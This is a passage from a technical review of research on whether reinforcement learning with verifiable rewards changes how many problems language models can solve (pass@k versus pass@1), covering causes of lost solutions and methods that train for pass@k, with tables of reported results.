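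The ProRL developers were partly right about puzzles. On three kinds, including colouring the points of a larger graph, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of its starting model up to the largest number of attempts. On a hard set of other graph-colouring puzzles, it solved 96% with one attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model. Both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts, so training let the model find solutions in far fewer attempts but did not make new puzzles solvable. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts it solved 30% and the starting model solved 40%.

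On AIME 2024, the starting model scored 93.3% at k = 8,192 and the first ProRL model scored 83.3%. This striking difference deserves little weight, because it amounts to three problems and random guessing would score practically 100% with so many attempts. The starting model may also have guessed the answers to some of the other mathematics questions that were lost after training. But outside mathematics, ProRL v2 lost 113 questions (of 175 lost overall) and gained 39.

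Simply continuing the run doesn't seem to help. *BroRL* (2025) found that ProRL's scores levelled off or fell when training continued with 16 attempts per problem. Continuing with 512 attempts instead gave scores about one point higher.

### Agents with a search tool

Zhai, Shao and colleagues reported the opposite pattern for agents in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. Some questions need two searches in sequence. For example, to give the nationality of a film's director, the agent has to find out who directed the film, then look that person up. They trained one version with reinforcement learning and another by fine-tuning on expert demonstrations, using the same 200 problems.

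| 100 questions of each kind, solved in 64 attempts | Starting model | Reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two searches in sequence | 77 | 81 | 73 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 89 |

On the sequential questions, reinforcement learning lowered pass@1 from 36.3% to 33.5%, but the trained agent's pass@k overtook the original agent's at around four attempts. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarged the set of questions the agent can solve.

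The numbers are too small to support that. The trained agent gained five sequential questions and lost one. If each of those six were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which was not part of the training, the agent gained three problems and lost three, which gives an idea of the noise. The evidence is stronger in the comparison with fine-tuning, where nine sequential questions were solved only by the reinforcement learning version and one only by the fine-tuned version. The study covers one 7-billion-parameter model.

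### Help on the hardest problems

GRPO learns nothing from a problem that the model never solves during training. It scores each attempt by comparing its reward with those of the other attempts at the same problem:

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) try to fix this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They sample up to 256 attempts at each training problem to find the ones the model rarely or never solves. They then fine-tune the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 of these. Next, they train it with ordinary GRPO on problems chosen to suit its current level. They run the whole cycle three times.

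They tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in pass@256 from the starting models.

| Test | Problems | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | −3.3 points | +12.4 points |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | +3.6 points | +11.3 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | −1.8 points | +5.5 points |
| Average of the three | | −0.5 points | +9.8 points |

The average counts each AIME test as much as MATH-500, although a single AIME problem changes that test's score by 3.3 points. On MATH-500 alone, the gain is 5.5 points, and most of it comes from two of the five models. For one of these, Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but the curriculum raised it to 88.0%.

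Some of the starting scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B solved only 12.2% of AIME 2025 with 256 attempts per problem, while random guessing would be expected to solve about 23%. Many of its attempts must have ended without a usable answer, perhaps because of the length limit or the answer format. Part of the measured gain may therefore come from learning to finish an answer. For this model, ordinary RLVR also raised pass@256 on all three tests and beat the curriculum on two of them.

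The method is also partly distillation, because the teacher's solutions bring in reasoning from outside the model. This fits what Yue and colleagues found. It suggests that a few dozen well-chosen solutions may be enough to change the outcome.

### One problem out of thirty

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) reports a typical small result. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had 30 problems, so the model went from solving 20 to solving 19. The paired formula for comparing two models gives a 95% interval of about −10 to +3 points for the change in pass@64.

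Verma notes that the test was small but still calls the result decisive for his own setup, and he cancelled a longer training run because of it. Cancelling may have been sensible, since none of the ten problems that the starting model had failed became solvable. But one problem is almost no evidence that training lowers pass@k.

In October, *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) made a much broader comparison, between 20 released models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and the reasoning models they started from. It split each change in pass@1 into three parts: finishing more answers within the token limit, being right more often in finished answers, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. The third part subtracts problems that only the starting model solved.

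On physics problems, at the token limit used in each model's training, finishing contributed an average of 1.7 points, reliability 2.6 and newly solved problems 0.3. Newly solved problems added no more than 2.1 points on any of the four physics and mathematics tests. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up when he drew new attempts or read the solutions.

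Failing eight attempts is weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model that solves it with probability p = 0.1 per attempt fails all eight 43% of the time. Even by this lenient test, very little of what the trained models solved counted as new. The comparison does not show whether the trained models stopped solving some problems at k = 256, and Yang included only models that already wrote long chains of thought.

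### A gain at every k

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from work on formal specifications, which use a language such as Lean to state what a program must do. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on 19,492 examples and then applied reinforcement learning on 8,579 other problems. The model passes a test problem if the specification it writes compiles, gives the right verdict on the test cases and is approved by several judging models.

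After reinforcement learning, the model solved 96.3% of 300 test problems with 256 attempts, up from 85.7% for the fine-tuned model it started from. It solved 33 problems that the starting model missed, and missed only one that the starting model solved. Its pass@8 was 88.2%, higher than the starting model's pass@256. So, at least for the values of k that people use, the subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical analysis, is too sweeping in saying that every gain in pass@1 lowers pass@k.

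The starting model was still improving at k = 256, but each doubling of k added less than the last (5.8 points, then 4.3, then 2.7). If each further doubling added about two thirds as much as the previous one, its pass@k would level off near 91%. This rough extrapolation gives no reason to expect a crossover soon.

Two features of the training may explain why this case is different. First, the reward gave partial credit, for instance to a specification that compiled but failed a test case. In 37% of the groups of attempts at writing a specification, no attempt passed, and the model would have learned nothing from those groups with a plain right-or-wrong reward. Second, many early attempts failed because they were not valid Lean. The share of attempts that did not compile fell from 49.0% to 15.5% over the run, and an improvement like that helps on nearly every problem.

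The comparison starts from a fine-tuned model, so it does not show what the base model could do. The same kinds of tests and judges supplied the reward and graded the results, so the model may have learned to produce answers the judges favor. Each specification has one version to read and one to run, and proofs confirmed that the two agreed in 99.2% of the accepted answers, but both could misstate the problem in the same way.

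The project also shows that distillation doesn't always widen the range of problems a model can solve. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had a 9-billion-parameter student write its own answers and trained it to match a 27-billion-parameter teacher's token probabilities. On the easier problems in another test, Verina, the student's pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, but its pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. On their own test, its pass@4 fell from 24.3% to 5.3%. The teacher and student had been fine-tuned on the same data, so the student may have had little new to learn from the teacher.

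### From small open models to frontier models

None of these experiments compares a leading laboratory's best model with its own base version. The trained models had at most 70 billion parameters, and at most 32 billion in the experiments with reinforcement learning. Leading laboratories rarely release the base versions of their strongest models. Comparing successive products doesn't isolate the effect of training after pretraining. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 on AISI's security tasks with one attempt and with five, but the two may also differ in pretraining.

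The losses that Wu and colleagues measured shrink from 3.7 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 0.2 for one with 14 billion. The models also had different developers, training data and starting points, so size may not be the reason, and the trend may not extend to frontier models. Frontier training also probably includes more of what helped in the exceptions, such as solutions from other strong models, partial credit and varied tasks. The small-model results are therefore a good reason to measure pass@k before and after training, though they can't be used to reliably predict how much it will change in a frontier model.

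The base model also needs more attempts to overtake the trained model when tasks are longer. Suppose the base model solves any short problem with p = 0.5, while the trained model always solves 95% of them and never solves the rest. The base model overtakes at five attempts. Now suppose each task consists of ten such problems and fails if any one of them is wrong. The trained model completes about 60% of these tasks. The base model has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each attempt and needs 935 attempts to catch up. With 20 problems per task, it needs about 465,000. On long tasks, the trained model could therefore be better at every k that is practical for a user, even though the base model would overtake it at a larger k.

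## Why can accuracy rise while pass@k falls, and is ability lost?

Training that rewards single attempts moves probability towards answers the model already tends to give. This raises accuracy on problems where those answers are right, but lowers the chance of finding a rarer correct answer on problems where they are wrong. Most of the lost solutions have probably become rare rather than impossible, although few experiments have tested this directly.

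### Betting on the likeliest answer

With one attempt, a model does best by always giving the answer most likely to be correct, but with many attempts it does better by varying its answers, as in the earlier example with two candidate answers. How much it should vary them depends on k. Suppose a model can narrow every problem to six answers. The most plausible one is correct on half of the problems, and each of the other five is correct on a tenth. The table shows how much probability the model should put on the most plausible answer to maximize pass@k, with the rest split equally among the other five.

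| Attempts (k) | Probability of the most plausible answer | pass@1 | pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 42% | 52% |
| 4 | 48% | 29% | 64% |
| 16 | 24% | 20% | 96% |

A model that always gives its first choice scores 50% at every k. The model that does best with 16 attempts has an accuracy below 25%, but it solves nearly every problem in at least one of them.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues prove two general bounds on confidence, the probability a model assigns to its top answer. Both assume that the model's more probable answers are right at least as often as its less probable ones.

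- The upper bound applies if a limited set of answers nearly always includes the correct one. A model with the best possible pass@k must then keep its confidence below a ceiling, which falls as k grows.
- The lower bound applies if the top answer is right more often than the second. Confidence must then stay above a floor, which also falls as k grows and is 100% for a single attempt.

In the example, the ceiling equals the probabilities in the table, and the floor for 16 attempts is 22%.

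They then measured confidence, the probability of the answer a model gives at temperature 0, in the Llama model they had fine-tuned to answer MATH problems without reasoning. Confidence rose steadily over four epochs, and by the end only a small share of the high-confidence answers were correct. Such a model mostly repeats its mistakes when it gets more attempts. Confidence also rose on AIME 2024 problems, which were not in the training data.

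The effect was much milder when the training examples included a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 4.3% after one epoch to 9.9% after five. Pass@64 rose from 51.2% to 61.7% after three epochs and then fell to 60.9%, a drop within the margin of error.

Training on easy problems did the most harm to pass@256, the chance of solving a test problem within 256 attempts. Early in the first epoch, a training step on problems of any difficulty raised pass@256. Near the end of that epoch, a step on the easiest problems lowered it.

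Fine-tuning on examples minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer. With enough fresh problems, this loss is lowest when the model's confidence in an answer matches how often that answer is right, which would be 50% for the top answer in the example above. The overconfidence therefore probably comes from repeated passes over the same problems rather than from the loss itself. RLVR does reward overconfidence, because a model that cannot tell which problems are the exceptions gets the highest expected reward by always giving its most likely answer.

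### Groups without a success

Limited knowledge can't be the whole explanation. During RLVR a verifier checks the answers, so in principle training can raise p on every problem the model sometimes solves. With unlimited sampling and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training would multiply the odds of a correct answer, p/(1 − p), by the same factor on every problem. A factor of 100 would raise p from 0.01 to about 0.5, and from 0.5 to about 0.99. Pass@k would then rise at every k. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, therefore looks for the cause in the small number of attempts that real training uses.

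GRPO scores each attempt against the average of its group, often eight attempts at the same problem. It makes attempts with a positive score more likely and those with a negative score less likely. If one attempt in eight is correct, it gets a score of +2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38, so a rare success has a strong effect. If all eight fail, the problem contributes nothing to the update.

| Success probability, p | Chance that all eight attempts fail | Average number of groups until one has a success |
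|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43.0% | 1.8 |
| 0.05 | 66.3% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 92.3% | 13 |
| 0.002 | 98.4% | 63 |

At p = 0.01, the problem gives no signal in 92% of its groups, and there is a 20% chance that it gives none in 20 passes of training. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems keep changing the parameters the model uses for every problem. These updates can make a habit that works on easy problems more likely on hard ones where it fails. If p falls before the model samples a correct answer, later groups are even less likely to contain one.

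Chance can also eliminate one of several correct methods. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay*, Li, Galhotra and Cardie (2026) simulated a policy that chooses among 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses were correct, with equal rewards and equal starting probabilities. The two sets' probabilities diverged during training, generally more with smaller groups of samples, although they would have stayed equal with unlimited sampling.

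In a larger series of 900 runs, some with sets of unequal size, 92% reached a point where one set averaged less than one response per group. Only 2.6% of those runs recovered within the next 200 updates. The simulation shows how a method can disappear, but losing one of two correct methods does not lower pass@k if the other still works.

### Where penalties send the probability

Penalizing a wrong answer lowers its probability, and the lost probability has to go to other answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anchored Policy Optimization* that most of it goes to tokens that are already dominant. When training lowers one token's probability, the gradient raises the score of every other token in proportion to how probable that other token already is.

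Suppose a model is choosing between three tokens, and the update penalizes the second. One fairly large step has this effect:

| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dominant | 60% | 81% |
| Penalized | 30% | 11% |
| Rare but valid | 10% | 8% |

The rare token becomes less likely even though a different token was penalised. Wang, Li and colleagues call this loss irreversible, because the model samples the rare token less and less often, which leaves training fewer chances to reinforce it when it works. Their remedy applies only to wrong answers, where it moves probability towards the other tokens among the starting model's eight most likely. It recovered 1.5 to 3.3 points of pass@k in their tests.

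Their estimate of how much ability could be lost is less convincing. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of reference solutions to 1,000 MATH problems. The next token in the solution was the model's first choice 84% of the time and among its top eight 97% of the time. They infer that a model limited to its first choices would lose 16% of valid reasoning steps. But a first choice that differs from the reference may be another way to write the same step, or the start of a different correct solution.

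### Losses on rarely solved problems

Zhou's account predicts which problems a model should lose. It sorts them into four classes by the base model's success probability.

| Class | p in one attempt | Chance of a success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | over 0.6 | practically 100% |
| Reachable | 0.1 to 0.6 | practically 100% |
| Boundary | about 0.002 to 0.1 | over 40% |
| Out of reach | below about 0.002 | 40% or less |

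In the simplest version of the theory, training pushes p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, to 1 if it starts above some threshold and to 0 if it starts below. If p is 0.3 on 60% of a test's problems and 0.01 on the rest, the model has a pass@1 of 18% and a pass@256 of 97%. If training then pushes p to 1 on the first group and 0 on the second, both scores become 60%. Accuracy more than triples, while pass@256 falls by 37 points, all from the second group.

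To test the idea, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition problems in two ways, with three runs of each. The first was ordinary GRPO. The second began by sampling eight answers to each problem from the base model. If at least one was correct, training used the ordinary GRPO update for that problem. If all eight were wrong, training instead penalized the model for departing from the base model's token probabilities on that problem. This penalty applied to about 70% of the problems.

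| Omni-MATH test | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 39.2% | 69.1% |
| GRPO | 25.1% | 49.6% | 68.3% |
| GRPO with anchoring | 29.0% | 58.0% | 73.0% |

Anchoring improved both accuracy and pass@256 in all three runs. Zhou also ran some alternatives once each to see whether a simpler change would work as well.

| Change to GRPO | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
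| None | 25.0% | 68.4% |
| Stop after 300 of the 1,000 steps | 25.0% | 70.2% |
| Penalize departures from the base model on every problem | 23.8% | 70.3% |
| Protect a random 70% of the problems | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Leave out the problems that anchoring would protect | 26.7% | 70.5% |
| Anchoring | 28.8% | 73.2% |

Every alternative raised pass@256 somewhat, but none matched anchoring on either score. Leaving out the hard problems was better than training on them, so some of the damage seems to come from the updates on those problems, and not only from training on other problems.

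On a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lowered pass@256 by 39 points in the boundary class, as the theory predicts, while anchoring raised it by about 2. These class figures need checking, because Zhou reports an average of 654 lost problems in the boundary class but only 201 across all classes, which is impossible if both counts use the same definition. The benchmark scores for the base model and for GRPO also match, to the decimal, those that Yue and colleagues published for a run of 150 steps, although Zhou trained for 1,000. An independent replication would be more useful here than a refinement of the theory.

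### Training for too long

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the fall in pass@k to training updates from problems the model can already solve. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 MATH problems, with eight attempts per problem. The share of problems with seven or eight correct attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training only slightly improved the model's reliability on problems it already solved consistently.

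Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose only 0.4 points, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while average pass@256 fell 4.6 points, from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Their remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG), gives each problem a weight that depends on how many of its eight attempts succeed. It first assumes that every value of p is equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how much a small increase in p would raise pass@16. Problems with no successes get the most weight, those with one get about a third as much, and those with four or more get none.

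BBG builds on W-RF, an existing method that gives correct attempts less weight than wrong ones. The table compares BBG, W-RF, and W-RF stopped early. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

| Test | Base model | W-RF, 20 epochs | W-RF, 5 epochs | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5%, 96.2% | 76.5%, 94.4% | 74.0%, 96.6% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5%, 78.5% | 38.5%, 73.7% | 36.3%, 77.4% | 37.1%, 78.5% |
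| Minerva | 24.4%, 80.9% | 38.9%, 77.9% | 36.0%, 79.4% | 37.1%, 81.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4%, 53.3% | 9.7%, 53.3% | 9.1%, 53.3% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

Stopping after five epochs recovered more than three quarters of the loss on OlympiadBench and half of it on Minerva, but accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower. BBG did even better, although the AIME gain is only three problems and each result comes from a single training run. The scoring also counts a response as correct if any boxed expression in it matches the answer, so a response with several boxes has several chances to be marked correct.

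These results suggest that, at least in this setup, reinforcing correct answers harmed pass@256 more than penalizing wrong ones did, contrary to the view that penalties cause most of the damage. With equal weight on right and wrong answers, pass@256 on OlympiadBench was 68.7%. With W-RF, which gives penalties relatively more weight, it was 5 points higher.

### Is one success in eight enough?

In their overtraining argument, Chen, Zheng and colleagues go further and argue that most RLVR updates cannot extend what the model can solve. If one of eight attempts at a problem succeeds, the estimated p is 1/8, which gives a pass@256 of practically 100%. They conclude that only problems with no successful attempts leave room for improvement.

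But one success in eight attempts is a very rough measure of p. A problem with p = 0.005 has at least one success in about 4% of its groups of eight attempts, and its pass@256 is only 72%. The paper is therefore wrong that pass@256 is indistinguishable from 1 whenever p is high enough to produce a success in eight attempts.

How much this matters depends on the mix of problems. If every value of p is equally common, problems with one success in eight have an average pass@256 of 99.9%, and the claim is nearly right. If p is 0.005 on nine tenths of the problems and 1/8 on the rest, about 35% of the groups with a success come from the harder problems, and the average pass@256 across all groups with a success is about 90%.

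On hard problems, those groups are also the only ones that reinforce a correct answer, so skipping them would be a mistake. BBG doesn't skip them, even though the argument for the method suggests doing so.

The opposite error is also common, as Chen, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. If a model's pass@256 on a problem is 99%, it still fails all eight attempts 87% of the time, so the problems with no successes include many that the model can solve.

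They also trained a version of the model only on problems whose eight attempts had all failed. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on both difficult benchmarks, while training only on problems with more successes tended to lower it. Under GRPO, which compares each reward to the group's average, the unsolved problems would have had no effect. Here each wrong answer got a reward of −1 with no such comparison, so training made all eight wrong answers less likely. The gain may therefore come from trying a wider range of answers rather than from learning new reasoning.

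### Problems gained and problems lost

Chen, Zheng and colleagues argue that RLVR does make new problems solvable, but that larger losses hide the gains. They gave the base model and the trained model 256 attempts at each of 976 problems from three tests. The base model solved 711 of the problems at least once. The table shows the changes after 20 epochs. It also gives stricter counts, which include a problem only if the model that solved it did so several times.

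| Correct attempts required | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

Some changes would occur without any training, because a model can easily fail all 256 attempts at a problem it rarely solves in one evaluation, then solve it in the next. Chance can also produce no successes in one evaluation and five or more in the next, but for any fixed p the probability of this is less than 1%. Across 976 problems, chance would therefore produce on average at most nine such gains and nine such losses.

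The 32 losses are far above that limit, so training did make some problems harder for the model. The three gains are well below it and could all be luck. The results were similar after two epochs, when the model had gained 70 problems but answered only three of them correctly five or more times. The evidence that training made new problems solvable is therefore weak.

### Wording, method and outcome

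Researchers often blame these losses on falling diversity, which can mean less variety in how a model words the same solution, in the methods it uses, or in its final answers. Only the outcome counts directly for pass@k, so a model that gives the same correct solution every time has a pass@k of 100%. Rewording a wrong solution doesn't help, but trying different methods does when one works where another fails.

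Li and colleagues measured how much eight responses to the same problem varied in their words, their equations and a numerical representation of their meaning. GRPO lowered all three measures by 14% to 29% in two small Qwen2.5 models, yet average pass@8 rose slightly, from 44.2% to 45.4% in one and from 59.9% to 60.2% in the other. In the smaller model, a method that rewards variety made nearly every equation in the responses unique, but average pass@8 fell to 18.9%.

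Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, separate method from wording. They define a strategy as a group of attempts where a training update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely. To predict this, they take the dot product of the gradients of two attempts' log-probabilities. A positive value means that reinforcing one attempt also reinforces the other. On MATH-500, solutions that used the same method had much higher dot products than solutions that used different methods, so the strategies roughly match what a person would call a method.

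Huang and colleagues trained a model to keep several methods in use. In one of their examples, it made ten attempts to find the eighth term of the sequence 125/9, 25/3, 5, 3. In three attempts, it wrote the numbers as powers of 3 and 5 and cancelled them. In the other seven, it multiplied everything out and then simplified a large fraction. Both methods gave the correct answer, 243/625. Within each method, the texts were over 95% similar, so the wording had become almost fixed even though the model still used both methods.

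This is only one problem, and the two methods differ only in their arithmetic, but it shows why less varied wording is poor evidence that a model can solve fewer problems. A better test would group solutions by method and check whether the missing methods were the only ones that worked on some problems.

### Erased or only rare?

A low pass@256 score doesn't show whether a model has lost the ability to solve a problem or just solves it rarely. If p, the chance of solving the problem in one attempt, falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%, and most evaluations would record the problem as lost. But the model would still solve it 92% of the time if the user paid for 25,600 attempts, a hundred times as many.

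The usual sampling settings can make a model seem to have lost a rare solution when it hasn't. Zhou and Chen, Zheng and colleagues both sampled at a temperature of 0.6 with a top-p of 0.95, which drops the least likely tokens. Suppose solving a problem depends on choosing the less likely of two tokens, and training lowers that token's probability from 20% to 10%. In software that applies the temperature first, the chance of sampling the token falls from 9% to zero. The model would then fail at every k, even though the token's underlying probability is still 10%.

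Measuring probabilities directly has a different problem, because a model that has only changed its wording can appear to have forgotten a solution. Li and colleagues counted a correct solution by the starting model as forgotten if training had made its exact text at least ten times less likely. GRPO caused severe forgetting by this measure. Their own method, which retrains the model on stored solutions that are becoming less likely, reduced it to between 0% and 4%. But a 500-token solution becomes ten times less likely if the probability of each token falls by an average of just 0.5%, which a change in wording could easily cause.

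The evidence that the loss is permanent is also limited. In Li and colleagues' simulation, lost methods rarely came back, but the simulation only continued the same kind of training. Li and colleagues did not try to recover the methods with a prompt, a hint or a few examples. Huang and colleagues did probe trained models with prompts and report that distinct strategies became increasingly inaccessible, but they were studying a more severe failure in which accuracy itself suddenly collapses.

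Even then, some ability can survive. One of their collapsed models was asked to find the energies of the particles from a decaying pion. It repeatedly reached the correct option but kept reconsidering and never finished its answer. A grader would record a failure, although the model could still do the physics.

On balance, the losses in these experiments look more like solutions that became rare than solutions that vanished. The models had usually found them only a few times in 256 attempts to begin with, so even a modest fall in p could remove them from the results. No experiment here rules out real erasure, though, and longer training makes it more likely. Four tests on the lost problems would help to tell the two apart:

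- Sample again at higher temperatures, without top-p and with many more attempts. New successes would show that the usual settings had hidden the solution.
- Give the trained model the first few lines of a correct solution by the base model. If it can finish the solution but almost never starts it, training has changed which method it chooses and left the method itself intact.
- Name the method in the prompt without giving any steps, and compare the success rates of the base model and the trained model.
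- Fine-tune the trained model briefly on a few examples of the missing method, then test it on other problems that need the method. If it recovers much faster than a similar model that never had the ability, much of the ability was still there.

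## Can a model be trained for pass@k, and what does it cost?

Researchers have trained models for pass@k both by fine-tuning on examples and by reinforcement learning. These models usually score 1 to 11 points higher with many attempts than the same models trained for average accuracy, and up to 4 points lower on pass@1. On a few hard tasks where training for average accuracy made little progress, training for pass@k raised both scores.

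### The gradient of pass@k

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps. The gradient of a score lists how fast the score rises as each parameter increases, so a small step along the gradient raises the score. Since the slope of 1 − (1 − p)^k is k(1 − p)^(k−1), the chain rule gives

gradient of pass@k = average over problems of k(1 − p)^(k−1) · (gradient of p).

For pass@1 the formula is the same, but every problem has a weight of 1.

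| Success probability, p | Weight, k = 1 | Weight, k = 4 | Weight, k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.004 | practically 0 |

With k = 16, a problem with p = 0.01 has about 28,000 times the weight of one with p = 0.5. Any problem with p above about 0.17 has less weight than it would under pass@1.

Training still puts little pressure on the very hardest problems, because a small step barely changes p when p is close to 0. If a parameter sets the log-odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), then p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) with respect to that parameter. Multiplying this by the pass@k weight, k(1 − p)^(k − 1), gives k·p(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1). That is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 0.06 for k = 16, so training for pass@16 pushes hardest on problems that the model solves about once in 17 attempts.

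### Fine-tuning on examples

Chen, Raventós and colleagues, who had traced the fall in pass@k to overconfidence, proposed a different loss for fine-tuning, called direct coverage optimisation. If the model gives the example answer with probability q, the ordinary loss is −log q. Theirs is

−log(1 − (1 − q)^k),

the negative logarithm of the chance that the answer appears at least once in k attempts. Its gradient is the ordinary gradient multiplied by a damping factor,

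k·q(1 − q)^(k−1) / (1 − (1 − q)^k).

For k = 256, the factor is 0.99 at q = 0.0001, 0.21 at q = 0.01 and 0.00003 at q = 0.05. Once the model's confidence in an answer is well above 1/k, training on that example barely changes the model. This can leave a batch with few useful examples, so examples whose factor was too small were replaced with new ones.

When the model writes a chain of thought first, q can't be computed exactly, because many different chains lead to the same answer, so it was estimated by sampling. The table compares the two losses for Llama-3-8B on MATH, with k = 64 in training. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@64.

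| Passes over the training data | Ordinary loss | Direct coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3%, 51.2% | 5.0%, 55.3% |
| 3 | 9.0%, 61.7% | 8.3%, 63.1% |
| 5 | 9.9%, 60.9% | 7.8%, 64.3% |

After one pass, direct coverage was ahead on both scores. By the fifth pass, it had gained 3.4 points of pass@64 but lost 2.1 points of accuracy. In a similar comparison without reasoning, each model did best when the number of attempts at test time was near the k it was trained for, so a developer has to guess in advance how many attempts the user will allow.

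The method needed changes for formal proof. Chen, Raventós and colleagues first applied the loss to whole proofs, with k of about 4,000, but this raised the share of MiniF2F problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model proved within k attempts only from 37.4% to 38.7%. They then applied it to each step of a proof, which keeps the model's confidence in any one step near 1/b, for a chosen b. The model then tries roughly b options per step and finds an m-step proof about once in b^m attempts. With b = 8, it finds a two-step proof about once in 64 attempts and a four-step proof about once in 4,096.

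A large b therefore suits short proofs with an unusual step, while a small b suits long, conventional ones. No single value of b improved results much, but five models with different values proved 43.6% of MiniF2F with a combined total of about 20,000 attempts, compared with 39.5% for the ordinary model with the same number of attempts.

### Rewarding what an attempt adds

In reinforcement learning there is no example answer to copy, so a method has to change the rewards for the model's n attempts instead. Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, derive rewards whose average effect is exactly the gradient of pass@k, for any k up to n. If c attempts are correct, each of those gets k/n, and each wrong one gets

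(k/n) · (1 − C(n − c − 1, k − 1) / C(n − 1, k − 1)).

The second factor is the standard pass@k estimator applied to the other n − 1 attempts, with k − 1 in place of k. A wrong attempt thus gets credit for the success of others in its group, which is correct on average but makes the updates noisy. For their experiments, Walder and Karkhanis subtracted what each group would have scored without the attempt. With right-or-wrong grading, wrong attempts then get nothing and each correct one gets

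C(n − c, k − 1) / C(n, k),

the share of all possible groups of k in which it is the only correct attempt. They used n = 16, which gives these rewards for k = 8:

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Reward for each correct attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.0006 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

They trained three models on MATH and on MBPP programs, with three runs per setting. They tested the models trained on MBPP on HumanEval. They don't report scores from before training, so the table compares training for k = 1 with training for k = 8. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@16.

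| Model and task | Trained for k = 1 | Trained for k = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | 15.9%, 35.0% | 14.2%, 40.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B, MATH | 22.2%, 42.6% | 20.7%, 48.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 51.2%, 56.8% | 48.6%, 61.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B, programs | 19.8%, 42.0% | 17.9%, 52.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, programs | 37.7%, 61.0% | 35.8%, 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programs | 67.4%, 72.8% | 63.6%, 79.3% |

The direction is the same in all six rows, which is fairly convincing, but the exact figures are less so. Llama trained for k = 1 reportedly scores 67.38% on programming with one attempt, 67.45% with two and 69.22% with four. Each extra attempt can add no more than the one before, so four attempts could score at most 67.59%. The scores for different k probably come from separate samples or different points in training.

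Results were quite different on an easy subset of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that were very hard for these models. Gemma 2 9B reached a pass@1 of 2.0% and a pass@16 of 8.2% when trained for k = 1, compared with 26.7% and 44.5% when trained for k = 8. During training, it solved 12% of the training puzzles at least once with k = 1 and 84% with k = 8. Llama's results were similar.

Training for the highest possible k, 16, gave a worse pass@16 than training for k = 8. On programming problems, Gemma 2 9B scored 66.4% with an earlier method that treats all 16 attempts as one group, and 71.9% when trained for k = 8. Having only one group makes the estimated gradient very noisy, and the noise apparently did more harm than the mismatch between training for k = 8 and measuring pass@16.

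### Rewarding whole groups

*Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO instead. Its method puts the attempts into groups of k and gives a group a reward of 1 if any attempt in it is correct. It then scores each group the way GRPO scores a single attempt, and each attempt gets the average score of the groups it belongs to.

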